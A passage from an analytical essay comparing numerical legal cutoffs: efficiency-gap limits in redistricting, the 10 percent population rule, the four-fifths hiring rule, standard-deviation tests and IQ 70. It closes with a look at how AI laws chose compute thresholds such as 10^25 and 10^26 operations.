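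The bill included a rebuttable presumption against any map whose partisan advantage exceeded 7 percent or one congressional district, whichever was greater. Within 15 days of a challenge, courts would have tested the map against two recent presidential elections and two Senate elections, according to The Hill's *Voting bill seeks to crack down on gerrymandering*. They could have done this before any election was held under the new map. To apply the test, the Brennan Center's *Analyzing Whether a Map Triggers A Rebuttable Presumption of Partisan Gerrymandering* calculates how many seats each party would win at an efficiency gap of zero and compares that with the number the party would win under the map.

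The bill does not explain why it uses 7 percent. The figure matches the one from Wisconsin, which Jackman derived from state legislatures, not Congress. The one-seat alternative makes the test quite different in small states, because one seat is more than 7 percent of any delegation with 14 or fewer members. The table gives each congressional cutoff as a percentage of seats.

| Districts in the state | Stephanopoulos and McGhee, 2015 (two seats) | Jackman, 2017 | Freedom to Vote Act |
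|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not covered | Not covered | 25 |
| 8 | 25 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 14 | 14.3 | 12 | 7.1 |
| 28 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 52 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 7 |

The senators' rule is very close to Jackman's recommendations for Congress in states with eight districts or with more than 15. It also deals with the problem of the single close race, because an advantage of exactly one seat does not exceed the limit.

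Stephanopoulos told The Hill that the bill was "really, really clear to the point of being mechanical". The newspaper pointed out that a map with a 6 percent advantage would still face the usual years of litigation. Any cutoff has this drawback, but the bill, unlike the 2015 proposal, at least let voters challenge a map that fell below it.

Massachusetts is a harder case. The Cato Institute's *Should Congress Regulate Redistricting* observes that Republicans regularly win a third of the vote there, but most of them live among Democratic neighbours. Their proportional share would be three of the nine House seats. The efficiency gap benchmark is half that, 1.5 seats, but a map that gives Republicans none still falls short by more than one seat and triggers the presumption. To use the map, the state would have to persuade a court both that the map was not intended to materially favour a party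 and that it does not have that effect, as Election Law Blog describes the test.

Senate Republicans blocked the bill in October 2021 and January 2022. Democrats reintroduced it in 2023, as Common Dreams reported, but Congress has not passed it.

### From zero to 15 percent in Missouri

Missouri's voters added the efficiency gap to their state constitution in 2018. Their amendment gave a nonpartisan state demographer the job of drawing state legislative districts and made partisan fairness a leading criterion. The demographer had to bring the difference between the parties' wasted votes as close to zero as practicable. Because the amendment set a target rather than a cutoff, nobody had to decide how large a difference was unacceptable.

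The rule never governed an election, because voters narrowly approved a replacement proposed by Republican legislators in November 2020, before the next maps were due. The replacement abolished the demographer's role, ranked fairness below compactness and keeping counties and towns intact, and allowed an efficiency gap of up to 15 percent.

The amendment's text gives no reason for choosing 15 percent. The limit is very loose, since few past state house maps had reached even 10 percent, and Wisconsin's map would have passed. In Missouri's 163-member House, 15 percent amounts to about 24 seats. The limit can stop only an extraordinary map, and a mapmaker can cite it as evidence that any lower gap is acceptable.

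### Utah's tied election

In 2018, Utah's voters passed Proposition 4, an initiative banning maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party. The legislature repealed it in 2020, and in August 2025 Judge Dianna Gibson restored it and ordered a new congressional map. According to the public radio station KUER (2025), she described some of the initiative's language as "general, non-specific" in her ruling. Lawmakers responded in October by writing specific tests into law.

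The main test measured partisan bias. An analyst takes the average result of recent statewide elections, shifts every district by the same amount until the parties are tied statewide, and counts the seats. The map fails unless each party wins exactly half. A second test compares a party's average vote share with its share in the median district, and allows a difference of up to 2 percentage points.

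Republicans usually win statewide in Utah by 20 points or more, so a tied vote there is purely hypothetical. Suppose they win 60 percent of the vote and the state's four districts have equal turnout. The table compares a map that keeps Democratic voters together with one that divides them.

| | Democrats kept together | Democrats divided |
|---|---|---|
| Republican vote in each district (percent) | 42, 66, 66, 66 | 57, 58, 62, 63 |
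| Republican seats | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Republican seats after a shift to a tie | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Partisan bias test | Fails | Passes |
| Difference between average and median (points) | 6, fails | 0, passes |
| Efficiency gap in Republicans' favour (percent) | 5 | 30 |

The map that divides Democrats and gives Republicans every seat passes both of Utah's tests, while the map that gives Democrats one seat fails both. The first map has the larger efficiency gap, and only it would be suspect under the Freedom to Vote Act's one-seat limit, which is 25 percent in a state of Utah's size.

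The *Ruling and Order* of Utah's Third District Court blocked the new tests in November 2025. Judge Gibson found that they effectively required the favouritism that Proposition 4 prohibited. Andrew Gelman and Gary King, the political scientists who devised the bias test, had limited it to competitive electoral systems. Gibson considered the efficiency gap appropriate for Utah if courts averaged it over several elections and used it alongside other measures. She also rejected the legislature's new map and ordered the state to use one of the challengers' maps for the 2026 elections.

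### Computer-drawn maps need a cutoff too

The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 1011* also requires a comparison of the proposed map with at least 4,000 computer-drawn maps. An analyst calculates how far each map's districts depart from the typical pattern, and the proposed map fails if its figure is higher than those of 95 percent of the computer-drawn maps.

Ranking a map against neutral maps accounts for geography far better than a national cutoff does. If almost no neutral map of Massachusetts contains a Republican district, a real map without one is not an outlier. The 95 percent cutoff also has a clear meaning, because by definition 500 out of 10,000 neutral maps would fail it. A drafter who thinks that is too many can choose 99 percent, so that only 100 fail. But a map's rank doesn't show how much harm the map does, and a party that can run the same program can pick a map at the 94th percentile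 and pass.

The result of a simulation also depends on the rules the programmer gives the computer. In Utah, Chen drew 10,000 maps for the challengers, and only seven of them (0.07%) gave Republicans all four seats. Sean Trende, who had testified for Wisconsin in 2016, drew 100,000 maps for the legislature, and 39,601 of them (about 40%) gave Republicans all four seats.

Utah's Third District Court trusted Chen's maps because they followed Proposition 4's criteria. Each of Chen's maps split counties only three times, the minimum possible, while Trende's maps most often had eight splits. Trende had set the program to ignore the boundaries of several counties, including Salt Lake County, where most of the state's Democrats live. Nearly half of his maps had a district in disconnected pieces.

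The statute further distorted the comparison by allowing only computer-drawn maps that passed the partisan bias test. Moving the cutoff from 95 to 99 percent would not correct that distortion. The filter raises the proportion of Republican sweeps in Trende's collection from 40 to 84 percent, and it would reduce Chen's 10,000 maps to 11.

Two of the legislature's own expert witnesses, both political scientists, were wary of relying on a single cutoff. Jonathan Katz agreed that no measure should have a "knife-edged" threshold, and Michael Barber recommended reading several measures together. That advice is sound for a trial but less useful to a legislator who needs to know whether a map is lawful before voting on it.

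### Maps that no longer last a decade

The efficiency gap cutoffs assumed that a map would remain in use for about five elections. In the summer of 2025, Texas Republicans redrew their congressional districts mid-decade to gain as many as five seats. In November, California voters approved a map meant to give Democrats a similar gain, and Republicans in Missouri and North Carolina also redrew theirs. PBS News' *Utah’s congressional maps must be redrawn right away, judge rules* (2025) reported that when Utah's lawmakers said there was too little time for a new map before the 2026 elections, Judge Gibson pointed to Texas and California.

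If legislators replace a map after two elections, a forecast based on the first applies to only one more election, and a lawsuit may outlast the map. The Freedom to Vote Act's use of past results would suit these conditions better. A direct ban on mid-decade redistricting would not need a statistic. FairVote's *How to end the gerrymandering wars* (2025) supports a House bill with such a ban.

Missouri's 15 percent limit covers only the state legislature, so it did not constrain the state's new congressional map. The old map had elected six Republicans and two Democrats, and the new one was designed to elect seven Republicans and one Democrat. If Republicans win 59 percent of the two-party vote, roughly their share in the 2024 presidential election, the efficiency gap would be 7 percent with six Republican seats and 19.5 percent with seven, which is above even Missouri's loose limit.

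### Which objections a different number could answer

Griesbach's complaint about persistence was largely about the value chosen for the cutoff, and a cutoff nearer 10 percent would have met much of it. The senators similarly addressed the problem of a single close race by adding a minimum of one seat.

A different cutoff would not have helped in *Gill*, because a statewide average cannot show what happened in Whitford's district. Utah's bias test also used the wrong statistic. With four districts, the lowest possible score above zero is 25 percent, and both maps in the table would have passed if the limit had been set there.

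In *Rucho*, Roberts objected to federal judges choosing any number without a legal standard to guide them. That objection does not apply to legislators or voters. As an example of what states could do, he cited Missouri's 2018 amendment, which required that parties be able to turn votes into seats with "approximately equal efficiency". Legislators therefore have more freedom than judges to pick a cutoff, but they also have more to gain from picking a convenient one. Utah's lawmakers, for example, applied the partisan bias test only to congressional districts. The maps for their own two chambers would have failed it, according to Utah's Third District Court.

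## Other statistical cutoffs and what crossing them proves

Federal judges refused to choose a cutoff for the efficiency gap, but they have used other numerical cutoffs for decades. Four examples from different fields are a 10 percent difference in population between state legislative districts, a hiring rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's, a gap of two or three standard deviations, and an IQ of 70. In most of these fields, when a result crosses the cutoff, someone must explain it, but crossing the cutoff does not prove that the result was unlawful.

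### Ten percent between districts

A map's maximum population deviation is the percentage by which its largest district exceeds the average, plus the percentage by which its smallest falls short. If the average district has 100,000 people, the largest 105,000 and the smallest 96,000, the deviation is 9 percent.

The Supreme Court reached the 10 percent figure case by case, then stated it in *Brown v. Thomson* (1983), describing smaller population deviations as generally minor. A state has to justify larger ones.

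Wyoming, the state in that case, could justify the 89 percent deviation in its House map, although this was almost nine times the cutoff the Court announced in the same decision. The legislature had given Niobrara County a seat for only 2,924 people, when the average district had 7,337, and the challengers attacked only that seat. The justices upheld the seat by five votes to four, leaving the map in place. Wyoming had consistently followed a policy of keeping counties whole, and the deviation would still have been 66 percent without the seat.

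On the same day, in *Karcher v. Daggett*, the Court struck down New Jersey's congressional map for a population deviation of 0.7 percent. The Court used the same statistic in both cases, but it reads the Constitution's provision on the House of Representatives as requiring districts to be as equal in population as practicable, while the Equal Protection Clause gives states more room in drawing their own legislative districts.

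Georgia's Democrats later treated 10 percent as an allowance and drew state House and Senate maps that each deviated by 9.98 percent, with too few people in the districts of rural south Georgia and inner Atlanta and too many in the growing, more Republican suburbs. A three-judge federal court struck down both maps. It found that the drafters had believed anything under 10 percent was safe, and that they had used that leeway to favour those two regions and protect Democratic incumbents. The Supreme Court affirmed by eight votes to one in *Cox v. Larios* (2004), without a full opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately that a safe harbour below 10 percent would weaken the one clear limit on how politicians draw districts. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, expected the ruling to encourage politically motivated lawsuits.

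A deviation of 9.98 percent is some evidence that the drafters were aiming just under 10 percent, because a mapmaker balancing county lines and population would be unlikely to land there twice. Motive is harder to infer from most maps under the line. Arizona's redistricting commission raised the deviation from 4.1 percent in its draft map to 8.8 percent in its final one, in which most of the overpopulated districts leaned Republican. It made the changes mainly to get the map through a federal review that the Voting Rights Act then required. In *Harris v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the map. It held that below 10 percent, challengers must show that illegitimate motives more probably than not outweighed legitimate ones, and it predicted that such challenges would rarely succeed.

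*Harris* remains the Court's leading statement of the rule. A map with a deviation under 10 percent is hard to challenge, but a court can still strike it down. Within three months of the decision, a federal appeals court struck down maps for the school board and county commission of Wake County, North Carolina, although their deviations were below 10 percent. States can largely no longer use Arizona's justification, because the Court ended the federal review requirement in 2013, after the commission had drawn its map. The cutoff did not have to change, because it never included a list of acceptable reasons for a deviation.

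### Four-fifths of the hiring rate

Suppose an employer hires 60 percent of male applicants and 45 percent of female applicants. The women's rate is three-quarters of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages one group.

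The 80 percent cutoff came from a committee that advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission on employment tests. The commission assembled the committee of 32 professionals in 1971 and published the resulting guidelines in October 1972, according to *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009). The testing consultant Dan Biddle later described 80 percent as a compromise between members who wanted 70 and members who wanted 90. He added that the committee would have preferred a statistical test but thought it too difficult for the state's investigators to apply. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978.

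The rule belongs to a disputed branch of discrimination law called disparate-impact liability. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination, and the Supreme Court held in 1971 that it covers practices that are fair in form but fall more heavily on one group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. A worker who sues must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then argue that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

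The four-fifths rule bears only on the first of those steps, and even there it does not bind courts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, acknowledges in its regulatory agenda for 2026 that it can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Even so, according to *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026), many computer scientists and practitioners who try to make hiring algorithms fair use the four-fifths ratio to measure whether a tool complies with the law. A ratio of 0.81 cannot establish compliance, because a worker can still sue over the remaining disparity.

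In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies worked on changing their own regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, declared the Uniform Guidelines unlawful in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who can be liable for effects alone will watch the racial totals and adjust decisions to improve them, and that doing this is itself discrimination.

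The opinion's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The example is less helpful than it looks because the law already forbade what New Haven did. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that the case still shows how the risk of liability gives employers an incentive to discard such results.

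That reply has some force, because a numerical cutoff lets an employer that is tempted to adjust its hiring calculate by how much. If the employer in the first example had 80 male and 40 female applicants, it could work out that hiring two more women would lift the ratio to 0.83. It could instead keep its decisions and prove that its test predicts performance, but the Guidelines make that burdensome. By the opinion's count, they call for between 19 and 34 "essential" pieces of documentation, depending on the kind of study.

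These arguments would apply equally to a cutoff of 70 or 90 percent instead of 80, since the office objected to the theory of liability and to what an employer must do after crossing the line. OPM, the federal personnel agency, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in July 2026. The EEOC planned to rescind their interpretive parts in November, effective January 2027, but had issued no final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. The proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

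Rescission would change less for employers than these announcements suggest. They would lose a convenient indication of when federal agencies were likely to take an interest, but Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991 without mentioning the four-fifths rule. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring private and state-law claims.

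### Two or three standard deviations

Courts can also ask how likely a disparity is to arise by chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a prisoner in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that officials had kept Mexican Americans off grand juries. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688. When n people are drawn at random from a population in which a share p belongs to a group, the number drawn from that group has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), or 12 here. The shortfall of 349 was about 29 standard deviations.

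The Court explained in a footnote that a social scientist would suspect that a selection was not random if the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations". This followed a scientific convention. In 1925 the statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested, for convenience, treating a result as significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme only one time in 20, which corresponds to nearly two standard deviations. Chance produces a difference of more than two standard deviations about 4.6 percent of the time and more than three about 0.3 percent of the time, so the Court's phrase covers a wide range. The difference in this case was 29 standard deviations, far above either cutoff. The county still had a chance to explain the disparity, but it lost because it offered no evidence of how officials had chosen the names.

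*Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), decided three months later, was much closer to the line. A school district outside St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. The answer depended on where the district could have looked for teachers:

| Comparison group | Black share of teachers (percent) | Expected hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
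| County and city of St. Louis | 15.4 | 62 | 6.5 |
| County without the city | 5.7 | 23 | 1.7 |

The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which labour market was right. The district had argued for excluding the city, whose schools were trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. A more exact cutoff would not have helped, because one labour market gave a result below two and the other gave a result above six.

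Even a correct calculation proves only that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. It does not identify the cause, and the 5 percent figure is not the probability that an employer is innocent. If an agency tested 100 employers who all chose fairly, about five would exceed two standard deviations by chance.

The opposite error is to treat a result below the line as proof that nothing is wrong. Investors sued Matrixx Initiatives, a drug company, for concealing reports that users of its cold remedy, Zicam, had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that investors had no need to know about the reports unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that doctors and regulators also act on other evidence, such as how soon symptoms follow a dose and whether a drug could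 plausibly cause them, and that a reasonable investor might do the same. The Court also said that companies do not have to disclose every complaint.

*Matrixx* was a securities case, so it did not change the use of standard deviations in discrimination law. That convention also seems less vulnerable than the four-fifths rule to the attack on disparate impact, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly allowed that statistics can be one kind of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose.

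### When the two hiring cutoffs disagree

The four-fifths rule measures how large a disparity is, whereas a standard deviation test measures how unlikely that disparity would be by chance. The number of applicants affects the test far more than the rule, so the two can produce opposite results. The table compares two hypothetical employers.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 48 of 80 (60 percent) | 6,000 of 10,000 (60 percent) |
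| Women hired | 18 of 40 (45 percent) | 5,500 of 10,000 (55 percent) |
| Ratio of women's rate to men's | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| Difference in standard deviations | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Test of two standard deviations | Passes | Fails |

To get the 1.6, pool the two groups. The small employer hired 66 of 120 applicants, or 55 percent. If men and women really had the same chance, the standard deviation of the difference between their rates would be:

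√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/80 + 1/40)) = 0.096

The small employer's actual difference of 0.15 is 1.6 standard deviations. For the large employer, the pooled rate is 57.5 percent and the same formula gives a standard deviation of 0.007, so a difference of 0.05 is about seven standard deviations. The small employer's difference would have reached two standard deviations with about 200 applicants, given the same rates and proportions of men and women.

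Both tests are working properly. A fair process could easily have produced the small employer's result, while the large employer's process almost certainly did not give applicants equal chances. But the large employer's disparity is smaller for each applicant, and whether five percentage points matter is a policy question. The four-fifths rule, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides for both situations. Agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and may act on a high ratio if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

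Without the exception for small numbers, the rule would flag many fair employers. If men and women both had a 55 percent chance of selection at the small employer, the women's rate would still fall below four-fifths of the men's about one time in nine. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often signalled adverse impact when the underlying groups did not differ.

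Boston's police department, which tested officers' hair for drugs, is a real example of the large employer. Over eight years, about 1.3 percent of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3 percent of white ones. More than 98 percent of each group passed, and the ratio of the pass rates was about 0.99. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the officers had still shown a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant. The court declined to require that the difference also be large in practice.

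The ratio looked harmless partly because it compared officers' pass rates. If the rule had compared failure rates, the white rate would have been less than a quarter of the Black rate. A drafter who uses a ratio has to decide which outcome to count, because the choice makes little difference when about half of applicants succeed but a very large difference when nearly all of them do.

### An IQ of 70

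In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, and left states to work out how to identify them. Alabama's courts require an IQ of 70 or below, significant difficulty in everyday functioning, and signs of both before age 18. The figure of 70 came from psychologists. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so 70 is two standard deviations below average. The cutoff in a widely used diagnostic manual was "about 70", but some states made it exactly 70.

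Florida's courts applied the figure most strictly, barring prisoners without a score of 70 or less from presenting any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had seven usable scores between 71 and 80, and in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) the Supreme Court ruled for him 5–4. The Court objected that Florida treated a score as final when experts would look at other evidence, and that the state relied on a scientific measurement while ignoring the imprecision its designers report.

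The standard error of measurement describes this imprecision as how widely one person's scores would vary if they could take a test many times without practice or fatigue affecting the result. About 68 percent of scores fall within one standard error of the person's long-run average, and about 95 percent fall within two. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), a prisoner's score of 74 meant a range of 69 to 79. The Court held that because the range included 70, Texas also had to consider how he functioned in daily life.

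The requirement to allow for measurement error leaves the cutoff at 70, but some higher scores may now meet it. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a 68 percent range includes scores of up to 72, and a 95 percent range includes scores of up to 75. Justice Samuel Alito has complained that the Court in *Hall* never chose between them. If drafters tell officials to allow for error without stating how much, they leave the threshold partly undefined. The same would be true of error in an estimate of training compute.

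If the bottom of the range reaches 70, the prisoner may present more evidence, but he still has to prove his disability. Courts don't require an allowance for error in every field. In *Karcher*, New Jersey argued that the 0.7 percent population deviation among its districts was smaller than the census undercount. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the census was still the best count available and its errors gave no reason to prefer unequal districts. The case for an allowance is stronger when a noisy measurement determines an irreversible outcome for one person.

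In *Hall*, the Supreme Court did not explain what to do with several IQ scores, and most prisoners who claim intellectual disability have more than one. Joseph Smith, on Alabama's death row for a murder in 1997, had scores of 72, 74, 74, 75 and 78. A federal trial judge called it a close case, considered school records, family testimony and three experts, and found Smith intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should combine such scores, but it dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith*, in May 2026 without answering the question, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the majority, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*.

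Alito, dissenting, argued that several scores together are more precise than any one of them. He suggested that a court could take the median, ask an expert where the scores cluster, or calculate a composite, which treats the results as one longer test. In his view, if a sound method put the prisoner above 70, the court could reject his claim without looking further. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that nobody had asked the lower courts to use such a formula and that no expert, including Alabama's, had used one. She also cited the warning in *Hall* that a test given in a consistently flawed way can produce the same wrong score repeatedly. Averaging scores reduces random error but does not correct an error that all the tests share.

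Smith's median was 74 and his average 74.6, both comfortably above 70. The composite is less reassuring for Alabama. For n tests, it is:

composite = 100 − (total shortfall below 100) ÷ √(n + n(n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between tests, which is 1 if the tests always rank people identically and 0 if their results are unrelated. The composite is lower than the average because scoring far below 100 five times is rarer than doing it once. Smith's total shortfall is 127 points. The opinions give no value for r, so suppose it is 0.9 and that each test alone has a margin of about five points. His composite is then 73.5, with a 95 percent range of about 71 to 76, and a court using Alito's method could reject the claim. If r is 0.8, the composite is 72.3 and the range is 69.8 to 74.8, so the court would have to hear the rest of the evidence. The value chosen for r, which Alabama's definition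 doesn't mention, could therefore decide whether the inquiry continues.

Leaving the question to expert judgment also has drawbacks. Alito warned that a prisoner's life would depend on which expert the judge found more credible. Sotomayor counted 43 cases with multiple scores since *Hall*, while Alito counted 56 using the same appendix. Justice Clarence Thomas would overrule *Atkins*, which would make the cutoff irrelevant.

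The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* notes that the question remains open. A month after dismissing Smith's case, the Court declined to hear Victor Saldaño's. Totenberg's *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (2026) reports that experts for both the defence and the state of Texas had concluded that Saldaño was not eligible for execution, but he is now likely to be executed.

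### Why some cutoffs lasted

Florida and Alabama used the same number, and the Supreme Court rejected only Florida's practice of ending the inquiry there. The other cutoffs also survived because their legal effect was limited. A court that thought 10 percent or two standard deviations gave the wrong answer in a particular case could reach a different result and leave the cutoff in place.

Rebuttal was most useful when both sides could use it. Wyoming could defend a map far above 10 percent, and Georgia's voters could challenge maps just below it. If 10 percent had been a safe harbour, the Court would have had to accept Georgia's maps or lower the figure for every state, and mapmakers would then have aimed for the lower figure. The 2015 efficiency gap proposal offered no similar protection against maps below its cutoff.

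Adding an allowance for error kept the IQ cutoff in use, and the four-fifths rule's exception for small numbers protects many employers from false accusations. Not every cutoff needed such an allowance, since the 10 percent rule has survived even though courts treat census figures as exact. Four well-known cutoffs are too few to show which feature mattered most, especially because failed cutoffs tend to be forgotten.

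The four-fifths rule had all three features: it was only a guide for agencies, employers could rebut it, and it made exceptions for chance. It was still losing federal support in 2026. Those features answer the complaint that a number is too crude, but the administration objected to holding employers liable for unequal results at all. The rule's weak legal effect had made it easy to accept, but it also made the rule easy to withdraw, since the EEOC could rescind its own guidance without a vote in Congress.

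Flexibility also reduces certainty, which is the main reason for having a number. Georgia held an election under its maps before the drafters learned that 9.98 percent was unlawful. A legislature can reduce that problem by listing in advance which reasons justify a result above the line and what conduct forfeits protection below it.

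## How AI laws chose their compute thresholds

The cutoffs in electoral and employment law came from past elections, court decisions, expert committees or scientific convention. Legislators who chose compute thresholds for AI had much less to guide them, because most of the models they wanted to regulate did not exist yet. They published only brief reasons for their choices, or none.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Further condition | Published reason for the figure |
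|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | None in the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 | None | Covered the most advanced models of late 2023 |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 | Model generates language, or images or video from text | Typical for a model with a billion parameters |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | None in the bill |
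| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Drew on earlier laws and bills |
| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Consistency with California |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the earliest of these thresholds. A company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its security and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23. The order let the Secretary of Commerce replace both figures. It also covered computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, so the thresholds for models and clusters were at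 least consistent with each other. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Unless the developer rebuts this presumption, it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's recitals explain why it counts compute but not why it uses this figure. The Commission explained the figure in a Q&A in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the law. It said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood such models well enough. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts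 for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) inferred much the same purpose from the text of the Act.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission added a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide which models count as general-purpose. This is the best explained of the thresholds. The Act's recitals treat a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission reasoned that training such a model typically takes about 10^23 operations.

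By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. At that rate, 10^23 operations would train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. Three months earlier the Commission had suggested 10^22, which would have meant 1.7 trillion tokens. Either is a large amount of data, so the Commission's reasoning determines the threshold only to within a factor of ten. Biden's order also used 10^23 for biological models, but for an unrelated purpose.

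### Very few models to learn from

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. OpenAI has not published the figure. By that estimate, Biden's threshold was nearly five times the compute of GPT-4, the largest model known to the public when he signed the order. The European threshold was about half of GPT-4's compute.

The biological threshold was different because at least one model was already above it. Epoch AI estimated that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. By the time California's legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025, a few general-purpose models had also exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, was several times over that threshold.

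The cost of training a model at each threshold is easier to estimate than the danger the model would pose. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that a developer would use Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 percent of their maximum speed, or 8 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to $104 million. A run at 10^25 would cost $10.4 million, and by the same arithmetic, one at the biological threshold of 10^23 would cost only about $100,000.

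Clark noted that very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and models than it had expected. Epoch AI's later count is consistent with that prediction. The Commission named two models above 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025.

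None of this evidence shows that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and supporters of the thresholds did not claim that it did. Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, he called the operation count "sort of the best thing we have". He was defending the choice of measure, and his point gives a drafter no reason to prefer 10^26 to 10^25.

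The efficiency gap cutoffs had a much firmer basis than the compute thresholds. Jackman had 206 maps and could check how often a map with a large gap later favoured the other party. Biden's officials could not calculate a similar error rate for 10^26, because no known model was above it. Smaller models had not caused catastrophes either, so no one could use past harm to estimate where the danger began. This left a wider range of defensible values. The two main candidates for a compute threshold differ by a factor of ten, whereas people argued over whether an efficiency gap cutoff should be 7 or 8 percent.

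A legislature could not have collected data on harmful and harmless AI models comparable to Jackman's election data without waiting for the disasters it hoped to prevent. That is a good reason to set a threshold on little evidence, especially if crossing it leads only to a report, but it also means that the first figure is little more than a guess.

### How 10^26 spread

Lawmakers in several places then reused the figure. Biden's order counted "integer or floating-point operations", and both California bills contain the same phrase. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill drew on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of the governor's expert group. The legislators kept SB 1047's figure rather than the EU's, but the committee did not explain why. It also described SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second",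 confusing a total with a speed, though SB 53 itself counts total operations.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with SB 1047's tests of 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to replace the cost test with California's revenue test of $500 million. She presented the law as building on California's to create a common benchmark. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

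Anthropic likewise took the thresholds for catastrophic harm in its 2026 draft federal bill from California law. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed this and said it was probably time to reconsider those thresholds, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

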